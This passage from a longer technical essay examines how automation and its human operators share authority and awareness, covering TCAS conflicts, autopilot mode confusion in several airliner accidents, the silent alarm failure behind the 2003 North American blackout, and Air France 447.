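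Airbus went further and let the autopilot fly the avoidance manoeuvre, starting with the A380 in 2009. The autopilot reacts promptly and in the right direction, and the pilots can still disconnect it. This removes the doubt that arose in the Tupolev's cockpit, but it also makes a wrong advisory more dangerous. An airliner usually carries only one TCAS computer, and the system cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder isn't transmitting. On 29 September 2006, a Boeing 737 and a business jet collided over the Amazon without any TCAS warning because the jet's transponder was not working, and 154 people died.

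### What an authority scheme needs

1. **One order of precedence in every document.** A reviewer should read the manuals for pilots, controllers and maintenance staff side by side. At Überlingen the right rule and a contradicting one stood in the same manual.
2. **Practice with conflicting orders.** The Boeing's crew had trained with TCAS in a simulator, but no exercise included a controller who ordered the opposite.
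3. **A plan for disobedience.** Designers should simulate a crew that does the reverse of what the system expects, and one that does nothing.
4. **Quick news for whoever has been overruled.** The Boeing's crew reported its descent 23 seconds after the advisory, and the controller missed the call. The BFU recommended that aircraft send advisories to the ground automatically.
5. **A fast way past a hard limit.** Pilots should be able to remove a faulty protection from memory, using controls within reach, and the designers should time how long that takes in a simulator.
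6. **A hazard rating that matches the authority.** If the crew can't overrule a function, the safety analysis can't count on the crew to correct it.
7. **Training on side effects.** After the Hudson landing, the NTSB recommended that Airbus operators teach more about the angle-of-attack protection, as the FAA (2025) records. A pilot who learns only that the aircraft won't stall may be surprised when it also won't flare.

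## Showing what the automation is doing: mode confusion

TCAS gives its instructions aloud, so both crews at Überlingen heard them. An autopilot works silently, and pilots have to read a few letters on a display to know what it will do next. The letters name a mode, which is a state that determines how the automation responds to a given input or situation. One climb mode holds the speed and lets the rate of climb vary, while another holds the rate of climb and lets the speed vary.

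Mode confusion happens when an operator believes the automation is in a different mode from the actual one. An automation surprise happens when the aircraft does something the crew did not expect, often because of mode confusion.

### How modes arise and change

Airliners have many modes because different situations call for different ways of flying. In cruise, pilots want a computer to follow a programmed route. When a controller suddenly asks for a new altitude, dialing a number into a panel below the windscreen is quicker. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) counted at least five ways to change altitude with one airliner's flight management system. The autothrottle, which moves the engine levers, has its own modes.

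Modes can also change without a command from the pilot. If a Boeing 737-300 pilot selects too steep a climb and the speed falls out of range, the automation drops the selected rate and switches to a mode that protects the speed. This helps a crew that has not noticed the speed falling, but the aircraft now climbs at a rate nobody chose. Designers could instead have the system warn the pilot without changing the mode, which keeps the pilot's command in effect but depends on the pilot reacting in time.

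Some commands change the mode as a side effect. The early A320 had three ways to enter "open descent", a mode that idles the engines and ignores programmed altitude limits. One was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target. Sarter and Woods believe that the crew of an A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990 entered open descent this way by accident. The pilots did not realise what had happened until ten seconds before impact.

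The main attitude display shows abbreviated mode names, but the target values may be on the panel or on a page of a separate keyboard unit. Pilots also follow the flight director, a set of guidance bars that show the pitch and bank needed for the active mode. The bars mislead a pilot who is wrong about the mode. After a fault, they can also reappear in a mode nobody selected, as they did on Air France 447.

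### What pilots knew about their automation

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45 percent that it had modes or features they did not understand. Pilots with a bad experience may have been more likely to reply, so the incidents they described are more useful than the percentages. Thirty-eight reports were about the logic of automatic climbs and descents, and 28 about mode changes that nobody had commanded.

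In one incident, a controller told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000, and the crew did not correct the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft flew past the point where it should have started descending, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. When the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path.

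Sarter and Woods then tested 20 airline pilots one at a time on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown such cockpits for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. Fewer than six pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks, but the results were different in unusual situations.

| Situation | What the pilot needed to know | Result |
|---|---|---|
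| Abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots | Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it | 4 of 20 said at once that they would disconnect it, and one of them could not explain why |
| Leaving approach mode to avoid other traffic | Three procedures work | 3 knew all three, and 7 knew none |
| Predicting the autothrottle's mode names during takeoff | Two names appear in turn | 5 of 20 named both |
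| Losing the radio signal for the glide path | The guidance disappears from the display | Some took several minutes to notice |

The pilots answered the takeoff question in words, and two of them said they would hold the levers back by hand, which might have worked. The researchers also built the flight around problems that pilots had previously reported. The study therefore shows that the gaps existed, but not how often they caused trouble in service.

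The study also suggests that surveys understate the problem, since one pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." The experienced pilots and the trainees differed clearly on only three of the tasks. Still, the experienced pilots rarely forgot to engage a mode after typing in a new target, but five of the six trainees forgot at least once.

### "33" near Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 with 96 people aboard was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. The captain had 162 hours on the type and the copilot 61, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. The crew were busy, according to the French inquiry's findings, which the FAA (2022) reproduces. They had accepted radar guidance to save time, but it had not lined them up with the approach, and they were still about ten degrees left of the track when they began their descent.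 They started down at the right distance from the airport, but the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet a minute instead of about 800 and hit a mountainside near Mont Sainte-Odile, killing 87 people.

The A320's control panel had one window for two kinds of descent target, and a button switched between them. In vertical speed mode, the window showed "−33" for 3,300 feet a minute. In flight path angle mode, it showed "−3.3" for an angle of 3.3 degrees. At 145 knots, an aircraft descending at that angle loses about 850 feet a minute.

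| | Vertical speed mode | Flight path angle mode |
|---|---|---|
| Window shows | −33 | −3.3 |
| Descent rate at 145 knots | 3,300 feet a minute | About 850 feet a minute |
| Slope | About 13 degrees | 3.3 degrees |
| Time to lose 1,000 feet | 18 seconds | About 70 seconds |

The match suggests that the crew dialled in the right number in the wrong mode. The inquiry considered this likely but did not claim to have proved it. According to Aviation Safety Network, the inquiry did not rule out a failure of the control unit, and said that the design of the vertical mode controls "could have contributed" to the accident. The match makes a random fault in the number unlikely. But a button that did not respond when a pilot pressed it would have produced the same descent, and both pilots died, so nobody could ask them whether they had pressed it.

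### Three other mechanisms

On 26 April 1994, the copilot of China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300, was flying an approach to Nagoya by hand when he accidentally moved the lever that starts a go-around, an aborted landing and climb. The captain noticed and told him to cancel it, but they did not manage to. They then switched on the autopilot, apparently to get back to the approach path, and it began a go-around. The copilot kept pushing the control column to descend, while the autopilot tilted the stabilizer from about 5 degrees nose-up to about 12. In that mode, pushing the column did not disconnect the autopilot. When thrust increased, the nose rose to about 50 degrees, the aircraft stalled, and 264 of the 271 people aboard died. The captain had read the mode correctly, but the crew did not know how to leave it or what the autopilot was doing to the stabilizer. Airbus had already offered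 a modification that let pilots disconnect the autopilot by pushing the column, but the airline had not installed it.

On 25 February 2009, a false sensor reading put the autothrottle of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 into its landing mode as the Boeing 737-800 approached Amsterdam. The left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, showed −8 feet when the aircraft was at nearly 2,000 feet. The autothrottle used only that altimeter, so it closed the throttles as if for touchdown. The autopilot used the right altimeter, which was working, and raised the nose to stay on the approach path as the aircraft slowed. The display showed "RETARD", the name of the landing mode, for more than a minute, but the crew were joining the path from above, so idle thrust looked normal at first. The stall warning came at about 460 feet, too late for the crew to recover, and nine people died.

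Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck the sea wall at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. The aircraft was too high on its approach, and the pilot selected a mode that made the autopilot start to climb, because the missed-approach altitude was set above the aircraft. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. This put the autothrottle in "HOLD", a mode in which it leaves the levers where they are. He believed it would add thrust if the aircraft became too slow, as it does in most other modes. The speed fell to 103 knots, 34 knots below the target, and three people died in the crash. The NTSB blamed the crew's handling and monitoring of the approach, but listed the complexity of the automation and gaps in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training as contributing factors.

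### Remedies and their evidence

Clearer displays are the most direct remedy. Airbus changed the A320's display window to show vertical speed in four digits, as in "−3300", which is hard to mistake for "−3.3". But the Nagoya crash shows that pilots may read the mode name and still not know what the mode will do.

Feary, McCrobie and colleagues (1998) tested a display that described what the aircraft was about to do instead of naming a control mode. Three groups of airline pilots each flew a complete simulated flight. The group that had first studied the logic of vertical guidance did better than the group with neither the training nor the new display, and the group with both did best. No group had the display without the training, so the study cannot show whether the display would have been enough by itself.

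Builders can test a display by secretly activating the wrong mode and checking whether the crew notices. Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, asked airline crews to fly landing approaches in flight path angle mode and tested whether they detected an error in the mode selection. The error was close to the suspected mistake at Strasbourg, and a questionnaire could not have tested whether crews would notice it.

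Removing modes gives pilots less to learn but also fewer tools. In Sarter and Woods's simulator, 93 percent of the experienced pilots used the quick panel for a task at low altitude, and 79 percent used the programmed descent mode when they were high and had time. Trainees mostly did the opposite, so the choice of modes was useful to the experienced pilots. Designers lose less than they would by removing modes if they instead remove hidden ways of entering them, such as the altitude selection that may have caused the Bangalore crash.

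Training helps if it covers how the automation works as well as which buttons to press. The training that Sarter and Woods observed relied on step-by-step recipes, which worked only when the situation fit one. They recommended continued training for experienced pilots, who can avoid the modes they do not understand and so never discover their misconceptions.

Designers can also search for confusing logic before anyone flies it. Around 2000, John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, described the autopilot and the pilot's mental model as two simple machines that receive the same events. He then used a model checker, a program that works through every state a system can reach, to find sequences after which the two disagree. One of his examples came from an altitude mistake that a NASA researcher had recorded with an MD-88 crew. In simplified form:

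| Event | Autopilot | Pilot's mental model |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects 5,000 feet and a rate of climb | Climbs, with levelling-off armed | Will level off at 5,000 |
| Aircraft nears 5,000 feet | Begins to level off, and nothing is armed any longer | Will level off at 5,000 |
| Pilot adjusts the rate of climb | Returns to a plain climb, with nothing armed | Will level off at 5,000 |
| Aircraft reaches 5,000 feet | Keeps climbing | Has levelled off |

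The two diverge in the third row, before the pilot can see anything wrong with the altitude. Asaf Degani of NASA and Michael Heymann developed a related method for finding the simplest display that still lets a pilot predict the next mode.

The search covers every case in the model, which no simulator programme can do, but it finds only conflicts with beliefs that somebody has written down. Surveys and simulator studies should supply those beliefs, because an analyst who has heard a false belief from pilots can easily include it. One example is the belief on Asiana 214 that the autothrottle would always keep the speed from falling too low. The search would find the Turkish Airlines accident only if the analyst also included a broken altimeter in the model.

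### The 737 MAX go-around fault

Versions U14 and U14.1 of the flight management software on newer 737 MAX aircraft currently have a fault. If pilots change the programmed path after a missed approach, the autopilot can drop vertical navigation, the mode that follows programmed heights, and revert to a simpler way of controlling pitch (Johnsson, 2026, *FAA finds Boeing 737 software issue isn’t a safety hazard*). The Canadian airline WestJet encountered the fault in November 2024, and Boeing notified 737 operators in August 2026. CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* describes the circumstances as rare and reports that a fix is due in 2028.

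The FAA delayed certifying the largest model, the MAX 10, while it reviewed the fault, according to AVweb's *FAA Delays 737 MAX 10 Certification Over Software Issue*. On 2 October 2026, a board of FAA experts found no safety concern, because pilots keep full control and the indications they get are "clear and unambiguous". Boeing and the FAA planned bulletins to tell airlines how to recognise and handle the change, and the FAA said it would consider action if new information appeared. It certified the MAX 10 on 20 October, according to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026).

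The FAA's reasoning is sound about control, because this fault doesn't oppose the pilot's inputs as the autopilot did at Nagoya. Its claim about the indications is weaker support, because "RETARD" was also a correct indication and a go-around is one of the busiest moments of a flight. Testing unwarned crews on the fault in a simulator would give better evidence than a judgement that the display is clear.

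Airlines have been more cautious. *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions* (Ostrower, 2026) reports that US carriers had avoided the new software for years because of this and other glitches, and kept a version nearly a decade old. The MAX 8 and MAX 9 can use the older software, but the MAX 7 and MAX 10 currently can't. United, which has 167 firm orders for the MAX 10, said in September that it was not accepting new aircraft with U14 (UA.News, *FAA may certify Boeing 737 MAX 10 despite software glitch*).

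Running the old version on some aircraft and the new one on others causes its own problems, because crews may have to switch between them. When Sarter and Woods ran their survey, three slightly different software versions were in use, and 54 reports described the computer rejecting an entry because the required format differed between versions. Some of those rejections contributed to crews missing their assigned altitudes.

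## Making alarms report their own failure: the 2003 blackout

Unlike a mode display, which always gives pilots something to read, an alarm screen is supposed to be nearly empty. Nobody can watch every reading from a power grid, so control rooms use software that alerts operators only when something goes wrong. If no alarm appears, either nothing is wrong or the alarm software has stopped. The first is almost always true, so operators learn to assume that no alarms means no problems. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped without warning. The operators trusted their quiet screens for almost an hour and a half, and that afternoon about 50 million people lost power.

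Engineers call this a silent failure, and operators can't easily detect one from the lack of alarms alone. Suppose alarms arrive at random, one every five minutes on average (an invented figure). The chance that a given gap lasts more than half an hour is only e^(−6), or about 0.25 percent, but with 288 gaps a day, one that long occurs about five times a week. Gaps of more than an hour would occur only once every year and a half, but an operator who waited that long on 14 August before suspecting a failure would have missed the loss of the first major power line. A monitor therefore needs to send a regular signal while it is working, so that operators can recognize a possible failure when the signal stops.

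### Alarms and the state estimator

Instruments at power plants and substations send readings of voltages, power flows and switch positions to a grid control room, at intervals from a few seconds to several minutes. Alarm software compares these readings with limits and expected states. If a line disconnects or a voltage falls too low, the software sounds a signal and adds an entry to a list.

A second program, the state estimator, calculates the voltages and flows across the whole grid. Only part of the grid has instruments, so the program works out the rest from their readings and a model of which lines are in service. Another program then uses the result to simulate the loss of one more line or generator, because operators try to keep the grid able to survive any single loss. If the model shows a line in service that is actually out, the measured flows don't match the model and the estimator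 can't find a valid solution.

According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), a wrong line status caused a bad result at 12:15 that day in the state estimator at the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), the regional coordinator overseeing FirstEnergy and its neighbours. To find the problem, an analyst turned off the setting that ran the program every five minutes. He corrected the model, forgot to turn the setting back on and went to lunch. Nobody noticed until about 14:40. By then another line had failed and the model was wrong again, so MISO had no effective early warning until 15:41. In the meantime, FirstEnergy's alarms had failed silently.

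### The afternoon of 14 August

A line "trips" when protective equipment disconnects it. The four lines in the table carried power at 345,000 volts.

| Time | Control room and computers | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| 13:31 | | Eastlake 5, a 597-megawatt (MW) generating unit in northern Ohio, shuts down. |
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives. | |
| 14:27 | No alarm appears. | The Star-South Canton line touches a tree, trips and reconnects automatically. |
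| 14:41 | The main alarm server fails, and a backup takes over. | |
| 14:54 | The backup fails. | |
| 15:05 | | Harding-Chamberlin touches a tree and trips at 44 percent of its rated load. |
| 15:08 | Technicians restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen. | |
| 15:32 | | Hanna-Juniper touches a tree and trips at 88 percent. |
| 15:41 | | Star-South Canton trips for good at 93 percent of its emergency rating. |
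| 15:42 | An operator tells the technicians that nothing is updating. | |
| 16:05:57 | | Sammis-Star trips from overload. |
| 16:13 | | More than 508 generating units at 265 power plants have shut down. |

The alarm software stalled while processing one alarm, and new data piled up behind it. The backup server took over the program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later. Identical backups often share a fault, as Ariane 5's navigation units did. Both server failures automatically paged the technicians, who did not tell the operators. After the restart, the computer's checks showed every program running, and the technicians didn't ask the operators whether alarms were arriving.

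Other equipment also appeared to be working. The paper charts in the control room kept scrolling, but their pens drew a flat line at the last valid measurement. The ordinary screens still showed real data, though pages sometimes took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of one to three.

Several people telephoned with warnings. At 14:32 American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring company, asked about the brief trip of the Star-South Canton line, which the two companies shared. FirstEnergy had seen nothing. AEP called again at 15:19, and FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had no alarms and saw no problem. A technician at AEP's substation had confirmed the trip, but AEP then decided to treat its recorder's data as a "fluke". The Perry nuclear plant reported voltage spikes three times from 15:35. A crew cutting trees near the Hanna-Juniper line saw it touch a tree, but when they reported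 this at 15:45 they named a different line, and the operator could see power flowing on that line. At 15:56 someone at FirstEnergy still thought AEP "must have lost some major stuff".

Each caller had one piece of evidence, and the operators weighed it against a system that seemed to show the whole grid working normally. If they had known the alarms had failed, the first call would have given them a reason to check the line.

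As the large lines failed, their load moved to smaller ones, which heated up, sagged and began to fail. The Sammis-Star line failed without touching anything. Its protective relay, a device that disconnects a line when it detects a short circuit, reacted to the high current and low voltage as if there were a distant short circuit. The relay worked as designed, as did similar relays on other lines as the overload spread through Ohio and Michigan. The final collapse took about three minutes, too fast for anyone to intervene. The blackout cut off 61,800 MW of demand in eight US states and Ontario. Some areas in the US had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost to the country ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

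### Finding the bug

GE Energy, which made the control room software, needed about eight weeks to find the cause. In The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), GE manager Mike Unum explained that a coding error let two processes write to the same data at the same time. This race condition, the kind of fault behind the Therac-25 overdoses at Tyler, corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an infinite loop.

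The alarm program had about a million lines of code, and the two processes could collide only during a window lasting milliseconds. At normal speed, engineers could feed the program alarms for a long time without causing a collision. They finally reproduced the crash by adding delays to the code, which lengthened the window. Stretching a one-millisecond window to one second, for example, makes a collision roughly a thousand times as likely on each attempt.

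Unum said that the software had run for more than three million hours at its users' sites without triggering the fault, and he doubted that more testing would have found it. By the rule for failure-free running, three million hours support a rate below about one failure per million hours. But GE sent its repair to more than 100 utilities, and 100 installations failing at that rate would together fail about once every 14 months. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, objected that makers of critical systems were ignoring existing research on building robust software. He was probably right that better methods would prevent many such faults.

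FirstEnergy's staff told the Task Force that the alarm software had failed before, in other ways, and one operator said its failure did not surprise him. Those earlier failures are a stronger argument for monitoring the software than a bug nobody had seen in three million hours.

### How much the software contributed

The Task Force named four groups of causes: FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own grid's weaknesses, its operators' poor awareness of what was happening, untrimmed trees, and weak support from the regional coordinators. It considered the most important causes to be the tree contacts and the operators' loss of awareness after the computer failures. One way to compare the causes is to ask, for each one, whether the blackout would have happened without it.

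Without the trees, the three lines would probably have stayed in service, because none had reached its emergency limit. The alarm failure would then have been a nuisance that technicians fixed overnight. Letting the trees grow that close was not an unusual lapse. FirstEnergy cleared its lines every five years, which was normal in the industry, and the crew that saw the Hanna-Juniper contact was working only three spans away.

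With working alarms, the operators would have known about the first lost line at 15:05, an hour before the cascade. They could have cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest. According to the Task Force's simulations, cutting 500 to 1,000 MW of load before 15:41 would have kept the Sammis-Star line in service. Later it would have taken 1,500 MW, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load. The Task Force said both that 15:46 may already have been too late and that a cut at any time before Sammis-Star tripped could have prevented the blackout.

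It's less clear that the operators would have cut load. They had no simulator training for emergencies, no automatic system for cutting load, and few switches for cutting it remotely. They did not routinely simulate the next possible loss, so they might not have understood how serious the first one was. Around 15:45 they realised the system was in trouble, but they did not declare an emergency or cut any load.

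If MISO's state estimator had been working, FirstEnergy would have received better warnings, but by telephone, and its operators were already discounting what they heard that way. MISO also lacked a signed agreement giving it authority over FirstEnergy, although the Task Force held that it should have issued orders anyway. Of these three problems, the estimator probably mattered least.

So the alarm failure deprived FirstEnergy of its best chance to stop the blackout, but it did not start the chain of events. In February 2004 a GE spokesman went further, objecting to reports that the software was the cause and saying that operators "had access to the accurate information" (GE Energy, 2004). That was largely true, but to find it they would have had to search many screens for a problem they had no reason to suspect, which is the search that alarm software is meant to spare them.

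### Ways to show that a monitor is alive

Designers have four main options. The table assumes that the alarms stalled at 14:15, and its intervals are illustrative.

| Design | When it would have warned on 14 August | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat every 10 seconds, with a warning after three missed beats | Within a minute, if the part that processes alarms sends the beat | A program that is running but ignores some inputs |
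| Watchdog timer of 60 seconds | Within about a minute, if the timer also alerts the operators | A loop that keeps resetting the timer, and faults that survive a restart |
| Independent display of the main lines | At 15:05, if someone looked | Faults in shared sensors or data links, and anything nobody looks at |
| Test alarm every 15 minutes | At 14:30 | Faults that begin after a test or affect only untested equipment |

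A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals, and a separate device raises a warning if the messages stop. It is fast and takes little computing, but it shows only that the part sending it is working. If a background task sends the heartbeat, it can continue while the alarm task is stuck. FirstEnergy's restarted server passed its checks this way. A better heartbeat includes the age of the oldest unprocessed event, which would have grown steadily that afternoon.

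A watchdog timer counts down to zero unless the program resets it, and at zero it usually restarts the program. On 14 August this probably would not have restored the alarms, because restarting one server left them frozen. Only a complete shutdown and restart of the system fixed them, early the next morning. Technicians and operators had discussed this step the previous afternoon but decided against it because they would have lost even more of the system during the restart. A watchdog should therefore alert operators when it acts, and designers should place the reset after the last step of processing an alarm, so that a loop elsewhere in the program can't reset the timer.

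Operators can check alarms against an independent display, such as a wall map of the major lines. Many control rooms had such a map, but FirstEnergy's did not. A few of its charts received data directly from instruments and kept working, but they mainly showed the grid's frequency, which was of little use to the operators. A display also has to mark old data so that operators don't mistake a frozen reading for a steady one.

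A test alarm is a made-up event sent from a substation through every link to the operator's screen. It is the only one of the four methods that checks the whole path, and it can find faults that don't stop the alarm software. *Summary of NERC Penalties*, compiled by the compliance consultancy Certrec, describes a 2017 fault at the grid operator SPP, where a database error corrupted the alarm settings for some equipment. A heartbeat would have continued normally, but a test from one of the affected sites would have failed. A failure goes unnoticed until the next test, which takes seven and a half minutes on average if tests run every 15 minutes and 12 hours if they run daily. Frequent tests can also teach operators to dismiss alarms without reading them, so a timer, rather than operators, should check that each test arrives.

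A heartbeat from the alarm process and regular test alarms make the best pair, because the heartbeat is fast and the test alarms are thorough. The device that checks them can fail too, so designers can wire a buzzer to sound whenever a continuous signal from that device stops. The warning has to reach the operators as well as the technicians, and after any repair somebody should send a test alarm and ask an operator to confirm it.

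### From voluntary to mandatory rules

In 2003 the industry's own body, the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), wrote the reliability standards, and compliance was voluntary. NERC identified seven violations connected with the blackout but had no power to punish anyone. The Task Force's first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with substantial penalties for violations. The US Congress provided for this in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and the first standards became binding in 2007.

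One of the current rules, NERC's *TOP-010-1(i)*, addresses FirstEnergy's problem directly. It requires companies that operate the grid to have a monitor that notifies their operators when the alarm processor fails. NERC requires the same of regional coordinators. The rule does not specify a design, but NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives heartbeat and watchdog monitors as examples.

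An earlier draft of the standard required an "independent" monitor, but NERC removed the word, so the monitor may be part of the same system as the alarms. It still must not fail when the alarm processor does. That requirement is right, but it is harder to meet on shared equipment. At FirstEnergy, every program on both servers stopped, so a monitor running there would have stopped too. Companies may also prove compliance with a system specification, which shows only that the design includes a monitor. An auditor would learn more by stopping the alarm processor on a standby system and timing how long the operators take to notice.

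## Returning control to the pilots: Air France 447 and flying skill

Unlike the alarm software in Ohio, which stopped without anyone noticing, an autopilot sounds a warning when it disconnects. A pilot then has to fly immediately, using skills that the autopilot makes almost unnecessary while it is on.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to program and leave the rest to the operator, who must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. Operators therefore handle the rare, hard cases without the everyday practice that would have prepared them. Manual skill fades without use, and so does the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault, because people most easily recall what they use often. Operators also need time to work out what is happening when they take over. Bainbridge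 concluded that the most successful automation, which seldom needs anyone to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

Long-haul pilots can get very little practice at flying by hand. In the three months before Air France flight 447 crashed, its three pilots logged a combined 458 flying hours and 21 landings, according to BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The copilot who was flying when the autopilot disconnected had logged 191 hours, 8 takeoffs and 7 landings. If we assume for illustration that he flew by hand for five minutes during each takeoff and landing, he had about 75 minutes of practice, all of it near the ground.

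### Four minutes and 23 seconds

On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud, with 228 people aboard. At about 02:00 UTC the captain left the cockpit to rest. He had implied that the copilot in the right seat would stand in for him, although the copilot in the left seat had more than twice as many flying hours.

The aircraft measured its speed with three pitot probes, heated forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably entered them faster than the heaters could melt the ice. The speed readings dropped sharply, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight-control computers changed to alternate law, a mode that does not prevent a stall.

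| Time | Aircraft | Right seat (flying) | Left seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, and the aircraft rolls to the right. | He takes the controls and pulls the nose up. His speed reading collapses. | His speed reading falls from about 275 knots to 60. |
| 02:10:16 | The nose is rising towards 11 degrees. | He moves the stick rapidly from side to side. | He says "we've lost the speeds" and starts reading out fault messages. |
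| 02:10:27 | The aircraft is climbing steeply. | He lowers the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. | He tells his colleague to go back down. |
| 02:10:36 | | His speed reading was not recorded. | His correct speed returns, at 223 knots. |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds. | He selects full thrust and pulls the nose up again. | He is calling the captain. |
| About 02:11:06 | All three speed readings agree, at 185 knots. | He keeps pulling. | |
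| 02:11:37 | The aircraft has passed its peak of about 38,000 feet and is falling. | He takes control back almost at once, without saying so. | He takes control. |
| 02:11:42 | The captain returns. Soon afterwards the stall warning stops. | | |
| 02:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea, falling at about 10,900 feet a minute. | | |

The climb slowed the aircraft. An aircraft that starts at Flight 447's cruising speed of roughly 237 metres a second and rises 2,500 feet on momentum alone slows to about 203, a loss of one-seventh. Thrust was also too low for level flight, because the crew had just slowed down for turbulence and the thrust locked at that setting when the automatic thrust control disconnected.

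After the stall warning began, the automatic trim moved the stabilizer from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute, as it had done at Perpignan six months earlier. On a conventional aircraft, a pilot who lets the speed fall has to pull harder and harder to keep the nose up, which warns them that the aircraft is slowing. In alternate law, the A330's stick gave no such warning. By the time the captain came back, the angle of attack was above 40 degrees.

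BEA simulated the first minute without the pilot's stick inputs. The aircraft would have rolled gradually to one side, but its pitch and height would have changed little. The right response was therefore to level the wings gently and leave the nose where it was.

### What each pilot could see

Both copilots had working pitch displays, which showed the nose as much as 16 degrees above the horizon, compared with about 2.5 degrees in cruise. This was the best evidence they had, and they could use it without a speed reading. The left-seat copilot also had a correct speed reading from 02:10:36 until well into the stall.

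Much of the other information was missing or misleading:

- No display showed the angle of attack, and the marker for stall speed had disappeared from the speed scale.
- The flight-control computers had a check designed to detect iced probes, and it worked. But the fault messages listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. None told the crew that the speed readings were unreliable.
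- One message gave a maximum speed and none gave a minimum, which may have suggested that flying too fast was the main danger.
- When the probes iced over, the altitude readings dropped by about 300 feet, although the aircraft had not descended that far. The flying pilot may have pulled up partly to regain height he had not lost.
- The two sidesticks do not move together, so the left-seat copilot could not easily see that his colleague was pulling.
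- A tone for departing from the selected altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning.

At about 02:10:40, the left-seat copilot tried to help by switching his colleague's display to the third set of probes. The right-side probe was just recovering and the third set was still blocked, so the switch probably prolonged the false reading.

The flight director made things worse. Its guidance bars vanish when the computers lose valid speeds and return automatically when two speeds agree again. On this flight they returned several times, in a mode that holds a rate of climb or descent. The target was a climb of 6,000 feet a minute from 02:10:26 and 1,400 from 02:10:47. The first target initially produced a nose-down command, because the nose was already so high. During the long stall warning, the bars commanded nose-up, and the pilot's pitch stayed close to them. BEA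 thought it likely that he was trying to follow them but could not prove it. The emergency procedure for unreliable airspeed includes switching off the flight director, but this crew never began it.

### A stall warning that stopped during the stall

The same iced probes also disrupted the stall warning. The angle that triggers it decreases as Mach number (the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound) rises, because a wing stalls at a smaller angle at high speed. In the first seconds the warning sounded twice, for about a second and then for less than half a second. It should have lasted longer, but when all three speed readings were far too low, the trigger angle jumped to about 10 degrees and the warning stopped.

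The stall warning later stopped for another reason. If all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and switch the warning off. This prevents false alarms when too little air is flowing past the sensors. But in the deep stall, the air came from so far below that the forward-facing probes measured almost no speed, so the warning stopped even though the stall was getting worse.

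About half a minute after the captain returned, the flying pilot lowered the nose. The measured speeds rose above 60 knots, and the stall warning started again. Lowering the nose was the correct action, but it brought the warning back, and pulling up could silence it. The warning restarted ten times, and at least twice the pilot responded by pulling the nose up.

This cutoff did not cause the stall, since the warning had already sounded for 54 seconds without a correct response. BEA thought it was probably too late to recover by the time the captain returned. But the warning's starts and stops made it harder for him to diagnose the problem. The altitude was close to where he had left it, and his colleagues could tell him only that they had lost control. Aviation Safety reports that the investigators asked Europe's regulator to arrange a review of how the warning behaves at very low measured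 speeds. A designer can find this kind of trap by putting a simulated aircraft in a deep stall, making the correct recovery input and checking that the warnings do not get worse.

### Startle and surprise

Startle is the body's reflex to a sudden stimulus, such as a loud noise, and it passes within seconds. Surprise is the mismatch between what people expect and what happens, and it can last until they find an explanation. The BEA used "startle effect" for both. It considered the flying pilot's first hard pull fairly easy to understand, but not his continued pulling. Startle can explain the first pull, but what he did over the next minute needs another explanation, such as the flight director, a fear of overspeed or the belief that an Airbus cannot stall.

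Other crews reacted similarly. BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which A330s or A340s lost reliable speeds in cruise. No data or crew account showed a crew carrying out the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and four crews did not recognise the problem as unreliable speed. The stall warning sounded in nine cases, and crews often thought it was false. Yet all 13 aircraft stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude, apart from deliberate descents. Their pilots mostly kept a normal cruise attitude or descended.

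So Air France 447 differed from the flights that ended safely in its sustained nose-up input, not in the missed procedure. Thirteen safe outcomes are weak evidence that such events were safe, because they are compatible with a crash rate as high as one in five. Airbus, the airline and the regulators had nevertheless taken the earlier events as a sign that the procedure covered the risk, and they concentrated on replacing the probes.

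In November 2003, the autopilot disconnected on another A330, operated by the Brazilian airline TAM. Both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them all the way, then pushed forward hard when the stall warning sounded. The load factor swung between 1.96 and −0.26 g over four minutes, but the altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

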